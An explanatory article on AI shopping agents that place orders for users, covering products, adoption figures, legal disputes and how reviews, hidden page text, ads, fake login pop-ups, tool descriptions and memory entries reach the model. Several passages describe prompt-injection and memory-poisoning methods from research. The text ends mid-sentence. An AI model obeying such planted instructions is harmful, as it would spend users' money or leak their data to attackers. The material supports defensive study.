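# Language-model agents that place orders for users, and the security risks of the third-party content they read

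## What a concierge agent is and who takes part in an order

A concierge agent is a language-model system that carries out an errand for a user, such as placing an order, by acting on outside websites or services. A user might type "order two bags of ground coffee for under $30" and go back to work. The agent then searches for coffee, compares prices, fills a basket and takes the purchase as far as payment, on a site that neither the user nor the agent's maker runs. Most of the security problems with these systems arise because the agent reads what sellers, reviewers and advertisers have written while it has access to the user's money and home address.

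### The basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text, and now images too, and produces text one small piece at a time. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The context is everything the model reads before it chooses its next action: the maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the content of any pages opened so far and a record of earlier steps.

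A language model by itself can only produce text. To buy coffee, it needs tool calls, which are pieces of output in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out as actions, such as opening an address, clicking a button or submitting a form. The software adds the result of each action to the model's context and runs the model again. An agent is a model working in this loop, choosing each step until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent more simply: "you give it a task and it will execute it."

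Third-party content is any text, image or data in the agent's context that neither the user nor the agent's maker wrote. In the coffee order, this includes nearly everything on the shop's pages, such as the product title and the reviews. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. It is indirect when an attacker plants the text in content that the agent reads during a task.

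### Chatbots, scripts and agents

In *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, Kahn (2025) compares ChatGPT's first shopping feature to a Google search. The chatbot suggested products and linked to the merchants' websites, where the user had to complete the purchase. If such a chatbot suggests the wrong coffee, the user has several chances to notice, because they still have to open the shop, look at the bag and pay for it.

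A fixed checkout script repeats steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as opening a product page, pressing a button and filling in fields. It can order and pay for the same coffee every month, but it fails if the shop moves the button. The script can't interpret anything, so nothing in a customer review can change what it does.

An agent chooses each step based on what the page shows. It can use a shop it has never visited, or look for another coffee when the user's usual one now costs $34. This also lets text on the page influence its next step, because a sentence in a review and the user's request both reach the model as text in one context. Shops have trouble telling agents from scripts, since both drive a browser automatically. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a set of Black Friday and Cyber Monday figures from a fraud-prevention company, warns merchants that blanket rules against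 automated browsers will also turn away customers who shop through agents.

The distinction between chatbot and agent is less clear in real products. Some systems find the coffee and fill the basket, then wait for the user to approve the payment. These still count as concierge agents because the model has already chosen the shop, the product and the quantity.

### The parties to the coffee order

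Eight parties can affect what arrives at the user's door.

| Party | Who it is in the coffee order | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who wants the coffee | The wording of the request, which accounts and cards the agent may use, and in many products the final approval |
| Agent maker | OpenAI, Meta or another company | The model, its standing instructions, its tools, and the points where it must stop and ask |
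| Marketplace | The site that lists the coffee | Page layout, search ranking, rules for reviews and ads, and whether agents may enter at all |
| Seller | The roaster or reseller | Product title, description, pictures, price, delivery and returns |
| Reviewer | An earlier buyer, or someone posing as one | The text and photos of a review |
| Advertiser | A company paying to show its own coffee | The words and images of the ad |
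| Card network | Visa, Mastercard or American Express | Payment credentials, fraud checks and the rules for disputes |
| Attacker | Anyone who wants the agent to serve someone else's ends | Whatever text or image they manage to place where the agent will read it |

Only the user and the agent maker have the right to instruct the agent. The attacker has no fixed role and may be one of the other parties to the order. For example, a seller can write a dishonest description, and a reviewer needs little more than an account to post a review.

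Marketplaces have already used their power to shut agents out. Amazon blocks Muse, the personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026. According to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), Amazon's reasons were that Meta had not told it of the plan and that the agents did not identify themselves while browsing. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that other retailers and service providers have banned agents too. An agent may therefore be unable to order a particular coffee from the shop the user wants.

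Under the terms of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for agents, sellers still set prices, ship goods, handle returns and deal with customers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). But the agent maker can decide which sellers its agents buy from. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026) reports that when Visa announced a separate agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, it said agents could use customers' cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved.

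An order also involves the card issuer, which is usually the user's bank, though American Express is both issuer and card network for many of its cards. In the American Express version of ChatGPT Wallet, the agent finds the product and prepares the cart, the cardholder approves, and the issuer checks the payment for risk (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). Disputes are less clear-cut because the agent acts between the consumer and the merchant, reading the shop's pages. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told reporters that Visa settles a dispute by asking whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant handled the sale correctly. He conceded that with agents, both answers might be yes and something could still have gone wrong in between.

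### The products since 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States. Operator read web pages from screenshots and used a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it needed no special connection to the shop. OpenAI left the riskiest steps to the user by training Operator to hand over the browser for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that sites use to tell people from bots), and to ask for approval before submitting an order. At launch, OpenAI also warned that websites might try to mislead the agent with hidden prompts, and it listed defences against them. In July 2025 it integrated Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent.

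Instant Checkout, launched on 29 September 2025, reversed this arrangement by having the shop connect its own checkout to ChatGPT. The user pressed a "Buy" button in the chat and confirmed the order, shipping and payment there. It began with Etsy sellers, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants on the shop platform Shopify. The connection used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. Kahn noted that users still had to agree to each step, and expected that they might not have to later.

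Global News reported that the feature made errors, that many merchants stayed away because of a 4% fee, and that OpenAI scrapped it in March 2026. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, citing reporting by The Information, describes the feature as only "scaled back". The protocol was still in use in November 2026, when Forter recorded ChatGPT orders placed through it.

The Visa agreement became public on 10 June 2026. At Visa's event, Forestell showed a ChatGPT user asking for wireless headphones under $150, which the agent would find and buy. News reports disagreed about how finished this was. Global News wrote that Visa had embedded its network in ChatGPT. Axios wrote that agents would "eventually" complete transactions, within spending caps and merchant restrictions set by the user, and that the two companies did not yet know what users would see. The Axios account fits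 better with the later timeline, since OpenAI did not launch its wallet until five months later.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, first for US Pro subscribers through "dots", the company's personal agents (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user no longer types a card number but still approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network supplies a payment token, a substitute card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop handles the real one. By 4 December, OpenAI and American Express had begun extending the feature to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan who hold American Express cards and have access to dots. Steele reports that OpenAI intends to give agents more control over time.

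Rivals have taken different approaches. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) explains that Meta offers Muse for free and hopes to cover the running costs with transaction fees. Google has its own checkout standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, and a partnership with Walmart that lets shoppers find and buy Walmart goods through its Gemini assistant. Amazon has concentrated on an assistant for its own customers. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the consultancy Kearney credited that assistant with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the business. That figure covers sales the assistant "supported", so it gives little indication of how often software did the buying. An assistant that works only in its maker's own shop falls outside the strict definition of a concierge agent, although the reviews it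 reads there are still third-party content.

### How many people let agents buy

Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Before the Black Friday weekend of 2026, the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' association, found that 59% of consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, NPR reported. That figure would include people who only ask a chatbot for gift ideas.

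The caution is reasonable given how agents perform now. In autumn 2026 Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The failures that Wahba describes happened without an attacker. Agents misread what the shopper wanted, or did not ask whether the television had to work for gaming. Visa has a stake in these findings because it sells payment controls that a nervous shopper might want, but it also earns more if agents buy more.

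Forter distinguishes between visits that begin with a click in an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed itself. The large holiday numbers mostly cover the first two categories. For example, Adobe measured a 91% rise over 2025 in AI-generated traffic to US retail sites, and Salesforce had forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion of spending worldwide in the week around Black Friday. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports both numbers and puts the share of transactions completed by agents over the same period below 1%.

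The Chinese business commentator 25号观察 (2026) gives a more exact figure in *美国黑五消费*, reporting that agents completed 0.4% of online transactions, worth 0.2% of the money spent. These percentages are hard to reconcile with Forter's data, in which the average agent order over the season was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. If agents' orders were more than twice as large, 0.4% of transactions would make up nearly 0.9% of spending. The percentages and the averages must describe different sets of orders, so the 0.4% is best treated as a rough estimate.

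Stripe's numbers are lower still. Landymore, citing the New York Times, reports that the company recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. Stripe sees only the payments that pass through its own systems, so this is not an estimate for the whole market.

Agent orders have grown very fast from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many in the Black Friday week as in the 2025 peak season. 25号观察 warns against reading much into such multiples, because a tiny base, new products and better detection all inflate them. Muse, which Forter had first detected barely two months earlier, placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, placed 19%, ChatGPT 18% and Google 2%. Forter's network is not a random sample of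 shops, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. Small purchases like the coffee are common enough. Over the 90 days to 29 November, 26% of agent orders came to less than $50.

Forter also found that in early September 2026, agents placed only 15% of their orders through stores' own pages and the rest through protocols such as the one behind Instant Checkout. By the week of Black Friday, with Muse in the market, the share placed through store pages had reached 80%. An agent that orders through store pages works with the same pages as a human customer, including their reviews and advertisements.

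## From a written request to a placed order

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide a shopping agent's work into four stages. The user sends a request, the agent turns it into a search query, the agent browses the site and opens items, and it buys one that fits. In their design, the purchase is a single click on "buy now". Most real shops also require a cart, an address form and a checkout page, so the coffee order takes seven steps here. The shop and its prices are invented.

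### The seven steps

The user writes "order two bags of ground coffee for under $30", and the model receives this request together with the maker's standing instructions. The request doesn't say how big the bags should be, whether the $30 limit applies to each bag or to both, or whether it includes delivery. The model can ask the user or choose an interpretation itself. Suppose it takes $30 as the limit for the whole order including delivery, since that is least likely to lead to overspending.

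Next the model needs a search query. "Two bags" and "under $30" are poor search terms because a shop's search engine mostly matches words in product listings, so the model searches for "ground coffee" and saves the quantity and price limit for later. In the design that Jacob and colleagues describe, a separate model writes the query. It reads only the user's request, and its only action is search[query], so nothing a seller has written can affect this step. An agent that starts on the shop's home page doesn't have that protection, because the page may already carry advertisements.

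The shop returns a list of titles, prices, star ratings and small pictures, ordered by the marketplace's ranking and by who paid for placement. The model decides which items to open and never opens most of them, so it can rule out a coffee based only on its title and position on the page. Here the top result is a sponsored pack of whole beans. The second is ground coffee at $13.50 a bag, and another is listed further down at $12 a bag.

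To compare the two, the agent opens their product pages, which contain descriptions, sizes, delivery terms and reviews. Two bags of the first coffee cost $27, and the seller charges $5 for delivery, for a total of $32. The agent then goes back and opens the page for the $12 coffee. Delivery is free, so two bags cost $24. The agent reads more text written by strangers in this step than in any other, and some of it may be intended to mislead the agent.

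An agent can find the right product page and still order the wrong thing, because filling the cart takes several steps. The model has to choose "ground" if the page also sells whole beans, set the quantity to two, and pick a single purchase if the shop also offers a subscription, then press the button to add the coffee to the cart. The shop responds with a cart page, where the model can check that the order is correct.

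The address form has fields for a name, a street and usually a phone number. If the agent is logged in to the user's account, the shop shows the saved addresses and the model picks one. It should pick the user's home, not a former flat or the office. Without an account, the agent types in the address from the data the user gave it. In both cases, the model chooses where the user's goods and personal details go.

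The checkout page shows the items, the delivery charge, any tax and the total, which the model compares with the request. In most current products, the model then asks the user to approve the payment. The shop's confirmation page is the first real evidence that an order exists.

### The loop in notation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe the agent's work as a loop. At step t, the agent observes o_t, for example a page's code or a screenshot of it. It reads the history h_t = {x, o_1, a_1, ..., o_t}, in which x is the user's task and each a is an earlier action. It then outputs the next action, a_t = A(h_t), where A is the agent. The action changes what the shop displays, and the new display becomes o_(t+1). The sequence of observations and actions up to the last step T, {o_1, a_1, ..., o_T, a_T}, is the agent's trajectory.

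The first five passes through the loop in the coffee order look like this:

| t | New observation o_t | History h_t | Action a_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's home page | {x, o_1} | Search for "ground coffee" |
| 2 | The list of results | {x, o_1, a_1, o_2} | Open the $13.50 coffee |
| 3 | Its product page, with $5 delivery | {x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, o_3} | Go back to the results |
| 4 | The list of results again | {x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, o_3, a_3, o_4} | Open the $12 coffee |
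| 5 | Its product page, with free delivery | {x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, o_3, a_3, o_4, a_4, o_5} | Put two bags in the cart |

The history at step t has 2t entries: one task, t observations and t − 1 actions. At step 5 it has ten entries, five of which are pages from the shop. The user's request is nine words long, while a product page with its reviews can run to thousands of words, so by this point nearly all the text the model reads comes from the shop.

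The agent rejected the $13.50 coffee at step 3, but that coffee's page, o_3, stays in the history. The model therefore still reads a review on that page when it chooses a delivery address several steps later. Many real agents shorten or summarise old pages to save space, which removes some of this text but may keep its gist. The model's mistakes also stay in the history. If it misreads the delivery charge at step 5, it uses the wrong total in later steps until a page contradicts it.

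The notation also makes the agent look more predictable than it is. A language model's output is usually partly random, and shops change their prices and rankings, so the same nine words can lead to a different coffee on a second try. Wang and colleagues run their tests in OneStopMarket, a working imitation shop that covers everything from product search to checkout and order management. They judge a run by the actions the agent took and the state of the shop at the end. This is the right test for a shopping agent because its final message can sound sensible even when it has ordered the wrong number of bags.

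### Ordering through the browser

An agent can use a shop's website as a customer would. Software commonly presents the page to the model in one of two ways. It can pass along the page's structure, either as code or as a simplified list of text, buttons and form fields. This gives exact prices and labels, and often includes text that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see. Or it can send a screenshot of the visible part of the page, and the model replies with places to click and text to type. A screenshot works even when the page's code is messy, but the model has to scroll to see more and read all the text from the image.

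Early systems made mistakes when reading text off the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for its first browser agent, reports that the model misread long random-looking strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses. It almost always read them visually, even when it could have copied and pasted them. A coffee order has few such strings, though it may include a discount code. Newer models read images much better.

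*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, describes a screenshot agent in commercial use. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Visa describes a pilot in which the startup Skyfire also used browser automation, to let a Consumer Reports agent demonstrate a purchase of headphones.

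Browsing a shop rarely requires an account, and some shops let guests check out. A logged-in session makes the agent far more useful, because the shop fills in the address and card and can list past orders. It also gives the agent more to misuse. An Amazon account, for example, holds payment information, delivery addresses and purchase records behind one password. An agent in the user's own browser can work inside a session the user has already opened. If the agent's browser runs on its maker's machines, the user has to log in there, which is why Operator handed control to the user at the login page.

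### Ordering through an agreed interface

Alternatively, the shop can offer functions that the agent's software calls directly. The loop stays the same, but each observation is a structured record instead of a page. For the coffee, the agent might send the product's identifier and a quantity of two, and receive a record with the price, the delivery options and the total.

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard behind ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the shop supplies a feed of product data. ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the shop, sends it the items and the address, and gets back an updated total each time something changes. The shop remains the seller and can refuse the order. The user needs a ChatGPT account but doesn't need one with the shop.

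Google's Universal Commerce Protocol has a similar scope. A shop publishes a machine-readable list of the functions it supports, such as checkout and order tracking, and the agent reads the list before it starts. The user can order as a guest or link an existing shop account to get member prices. If the agent can't supply something the shop needs, the shop can send the user to its own page to finish the order.

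The other two standards are more general. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets any service, not only a shop, describe its functions to a model. WebMCP is a proposal for doing this inside a web page, so that an agent in the browser can call a shop's "add to cart" function without having to find the button.

| Route | What the agent gets back | Logged-in state |
|---|---|---|
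| Browser, page structure | The page's text and controls, sometimes including hidden parts | None for browsing or guest checkout; a shop session for saved addresses, cards and orders |
| Browser, screenshot | A picture of the visible part of the page | The same |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Product data, then a checkout record with items, delivery options, tax and total | An account with the assistant; no shop account |
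| Universal Commerce Protocol | The shop's supported functions, then checkout and order records | None for a guest; a linked shop account for member benefits |
| Model Context Protocol | Whatever the service's functions return, often text or structured data | Depends on the service; usually the user's permission for anything tied to an account |
| WebMCP | The results of functions that the open page offers | Whatever session the user has in that browser |

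An interface prevents several kinds of error. The agent can't press the wrong button, and the shop calculates the total itself. The agent still reads third-party content, though, because product titles and descriptions come from sellers. An interface also works only with shops that have built it. Forter found that agents placed most of their orders through ordinary store pages in the week of Black Friday 2026, and this limited availability is a large part of the reason.

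### Why some retailers block the browser route

Shops had reasons to distrust automated browsers long before agents arrived. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that malicious bots copy shops' prices and try out stolen credit cards. To address this, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a customer's agent show a merchant cryptographically that it is authorised. Blocking all unidentified automation is cruder, but a shop can do it without waiting for agent makers to adopt a protocol.

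Amazon's complaints about Meta's Muse go beyond identification. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and that it scrapes account data. Amazon adds that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so customers see products that aren't based on their history. It began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Both companies' claims could be partly true, because Meta's systems may keep passwords that Muse's model never sees.

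Stores also have a financial reason to block agents. A person buying coffee sees advertisements and suggestions before checkout, and an agent may ignore all of them. Perplexity has argued in court that Amazon is trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Amazon is also building its own agents, so its security concerns and its commercial interests both favor blocking Perplexity's, and the block alone isn't enough to tell which matters more.

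Other retailers have tried to keep their customers without blocking every agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's assistant Sparky takes over the basket. Amazon risks less by refusing agents, since 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were still completed on its website, according to PYMNTS.

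### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. The technical dispute was over the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the Assistant.

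In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and, as Jones Day notes, required the company to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. The appeals court put the order on hold, then threw it out on 4 August.

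The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon when the Assistant shops there. Amazon argued that Perplexity does, because its servers direct an agent that acts autonomously, while an ordinary browser only displays pages. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. Smith, writing for the court, conceded that almost no earlier case dealt with agents and that neither side's main precedent fitted well. But the law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and the court treated the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange data with the user's computer and never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

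This reasoning depends heavily on where the browser runs. Comet runs on the user's machine, but Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's, so the shop exchanged data with the agent maker's computer. The opinion doesn't settle that case, and such an agent would find it harder to use the same defence. Although the ruling denied Amazon a court order, it gave agents no right of access. Amazon could still block them by technical means, and did so with Muse the following month.

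Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin writes that Amazon now relies on contract law, where the question is whether using the agent breaks the conditions Amazon's customers accept. The August ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit continues, and Perplexity may lose on the contract claim even if the hacking claim fails.

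### How often orders go wrong with no attacker

Agents get orders wrong even when no one is trying to deceive them. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included a food delivery order with the wrong item. The result dates from January 2025, and the tasks were too varied to give an error rate for shopping.

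Visa's autumn 2026 test of 22 agents is more recent and covers only shopping. According to Visa's release (2026), the agents were AI models from 12 labs, and each attempted each of 15 scenarios three times, for 990 runs in all. In each scenario, a simulated customer initially left some requirements unstated, and the model had to discover them through conversation. To pass, it had to uncover all the requirements set for the task and then make the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product fitted.

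The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, names the Gemini and Muse agents as the top scorers. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements by asking questions had an average pass rate of 70.2%, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a model that misses a requirement fails automatically. More expensive models also did better, but by a smaller margin. The five most expensive to run passed 67.1% of the time, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%.

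A model passed all three attempts at a scenario in only 34.2% of cases. If every attempt had the same 57.2% chance of success, independent of the others, the figure would have been about 19%. So some combinations of model and scenario succeeded dependably and others failed repeatedly. For a user, one good order is only weak evidence that the next will go well.

The model still bought something in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because Visa also counted a run as failed when the model chose a suitable product without asking enough to justify the choice. The share of customers who would have received something unsuitable is therefore probably lower than the 42.8% failure rate.

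Visa's announcement in Taiwan a week later gave a slightly lower overall pass rate of 56.6%, according to *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026). The best and worst scores were the same, and the difference in the overall rate, about six runs in 990, is too small to matter.

The coffee order should be easier than Visa's scenarios because the user has already named the product, the quantity and the price limit. But Visa's test ended at the decision to buy, so its results don't cover later errors, such as sending the right coffee to an old address. Visa says it will extend the benchmark to checkout, payment and order placement.

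## How other people's text and images reach the model

When the agent opens the product page for the $12 coffee, the shop's server sends back HTML and headers, which are a few lines of technical information that browsers never display. The HTML is the page's code, and it contains the seller's description, the reviews, styling, scripts and programmers' comments. The scripts then load more material, often including advertisements from another company's server. The agent's software has to turn all this into something short enough for a model to read, and the method it uses determines which of the strangers' words reach the model.

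### From a web page to model input

HTML takes up a lot of space. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field for a weight in kilograms needs more than 100 lines of code. Many agents therefore read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers (programs that read pages aloud to blind people). The tree describes the same field in a few lines and, according to *FocusAgent* (2025), cuts a page's content to about a tenth. But many sites don't label their buttons and fields properly, so designers often give the model a screenshot as well.

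*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an old Wikipedia home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. The tree lists each heading and link on a numbered line with its text, but gives no colours or font sizes. If a seller adds white text on a white background to a product description, a shopper won't notice it, and neither will a model that sees only a screenshot. But the text usually stays in the accessibility tree, with no sign that it is white, and it also survives if the software strips out the code and keeps the words. A programmer's comment reaches only a model that reads the HTML itself, and a model needs the image to read lettering in a product photo.

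*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that the accessibility tree also leaves out hidden form fields, which the browser still submits with the form. If a shop used such a field to make the coffee a monthly subscription, the agent could submit it without the model having read it. *Not an A11y* (2026) explains that Android's accessibility tree may instead expose hidden interface text, and that agents can also pick up text from notifications, calendar entries and contacts. A message that arrives during the coffee order could therefore enter the model's context.

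If the page is still too long, the software shortens it. *WebOperator* (2025) gives the model the whole tree when it fits, and otherwise only the part on screen, with the option to scroll. The text-based agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) has a limit of 26,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When the conversation exceeds the limit, the software replaces the oldest steps with a short summary of facts. It always keeps the standing instructions and the latest page.

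Cutting removes text according to its position or age, regardless of who wrote it, so the model may see an advertisement at the top of a page but not a review far down. Summaries can also hide where a claim came from. If the seller of the $13.50 coffee describes it as the shop's official choice, a summary might record that as a fact about the coffee, and the model would then read the seller's claim as part of its own notes.

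Finally, the software adds the shortened page to the instructions and the rest of the context, and the model reads it all as one sequence of tokens.

### Who can write to the context

The last column of this table is accurate only if the user looks at the same pages as the agent. A user who has gone back to work may see only the basket when the agent asks for approval.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Would the user see it? |
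|---|---|---|
| Product titles and descriptions | The seller | Yes, apart from any text hidden by styling |
| Reviews and ratings | Anyone the marketplace allows to post | Yes, after scrolling far enough |
| Advertisements | The advertiser and the company that delivers the ad | Usually, though the user's browser may get a different ad |
| Images | Sellers and reviewers | The picture, but perhaps not tiny or faint lettering in it |
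| Page code | The marketplace, and sellers through some of the fields they fill in | No |
| Pop-ups and login pages | The marketplace, an advertiser or the operator of a fake page | Yes, if the user is watching the browser |
| Tool descriptions and results | The service that offers the tool; results may include sellers' text | Rarely |
| Messages from a seller's agent | The seller, or the company that supplies the agent | Only if the product displays the conversation |
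| Memory from earlier tasks | The agent's software, using anything the agent has read | Usually only on a settings page |

Sellers can influence the choice of coffee without knowing anything about the user. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* by letting a provider write only the text attached to its own product. The text contained instructions for the agent to favour the product, connect it with what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent then supplied the personal reasons itself. A roaster can't know that the user likes mild coffee, for instance, but an agent that does could present the roaster's product as a match. Simulated users chose the provider's product more often in every setting tested. The product always met their basic requirements, so the experiment tested steering between reasonable options, which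 a real user would find hard to notice.

Far more people can write reviews than product descriptions. When Wang and colleagues ran their attacks in the imitation shop OneStopMarket, they let attackers change only reviews, ratings and sellers' product data, all of which ordinary marketplace participants can write without breaking into the site.

On the open web, site operators plant most of the instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of such instructions and checked the matches, confirming 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages. Site operators had written 80.6% of them, outside contributors such as people posting job adverts 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. Many operators wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to expose automated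 visitors, not to influence purchases. The search relied on known phrases, so it would miss a review that steers an agent in more ordinary language.

Two further data sources brought the total to 15,387 planted instructions, 87% of which were invisible to people. About 70% of the total were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and data meant for search engines, and styling hid many of the others. An agent that reads the accessibility tree wouldn't receive the headers or comments, so its model reads fewer planted instructions than the page contains.

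Advertisements and other embedded elements let outsiders add content to a shop's page without posting anything on the shop's site. The address bar shows the shop's name even when part of the page comes from another company. A model that reads screenshots can also pick up text inside images, such as an ad or a reviewer's photo of a coffee bag.

Pop-ups are harder for an agent to judge because it sometimes has to act on them. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied real web pages and added a pop-up with a login button, a close button and a message that made logging in seem necessary. The login button led to a fake login page with a form for sensitive information. The attacker didn't know the user's task and didn't need to, because logging in is a plausible step in almost any task. Guo and colleagues cite a survey that found login pages on 358,900 domains among the million most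 popular sites. In the coffee order, a demand to log in before seeing the delivery charge would look like many genuine login requests.

Tool descriptions can enter the context before the agent opens any product page. Under the Model Context Protocol, this happens when the agent's software registers a service, as *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains. The model chooses tools by reading these descriptions, and *MCP-38* (2026) warns that they can contain text that the user interface doesn't show. Checking a description once is not enough, because the protocol doesn't tie it to a fixed version. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that a service can pass an inspection and behave differently later.

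*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes how a web page using WebMCP gives the agent each function's name, description and input format, plus a hint about whether the function only reads data. Because the page can change its functions during a task, a dishonest page could swap one for another. It could also describe an input so that the model fills in the user's phone number when only a quantity is needed. However, *MCP-ITP* reports that earlier injection methods mostly fail when moved into tool descriptions, so attackers can't simply reuse the text they plant in web pages.

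A seller's own agent can make requests that fit naturally into the conversation. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants in conversations with outside agents about travel, real estate and insurance. In one example, the outside agent asks about the user's retirement plans, saying this would help it find a suitable home. The paper distinguishes between data unrelated to the task, data that is related but private, and data that is useful when shared in general terms. For the coffee, a postcode may be enough to get a delivery quote. A request for the user's full address and phone number at that stage would go too far, but a filter that looks for strange commands wouldn't catch it.

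Third-party text saved in an agent's memory can affect later tasks. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts, from 31 companies, to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. The companies typically put the link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and says their success varied between assistants and over time. If a coffee roaster's attempt succeeded in October, the agent could treat the roaster as the user's own preference when it shops in December.

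Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attack that needs no click. A document found during a routine web search can alter the agent's memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing unusual visible at either point. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that develop across sessions, so nobody has good figures for how often this would succeed.

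### The coffee order as one sequence

This shortened context for the coffee order shows who wrote each part. All the text is invented, and nobody in it is trying to attack the agent.

| Author | Text |
|---|---|
| Agent maker | Help the user shop online. Ask before paying. |
| User | Order two bags of ground coffee for under $30. |
| Model, at an earlier step | Opened the page of the $12 coffee. |
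| Marketplace | Select a delivery address before checkout. |
| Seller | House blend, $12 a bag, free delivery. Choose whole bean or ground. |
| Reviewer | Great coffee. Get the dark roast instead, and order three bags because they go fast. |
| Advertiser | Try our new espresso machine today. |

Without the labels, this remains:

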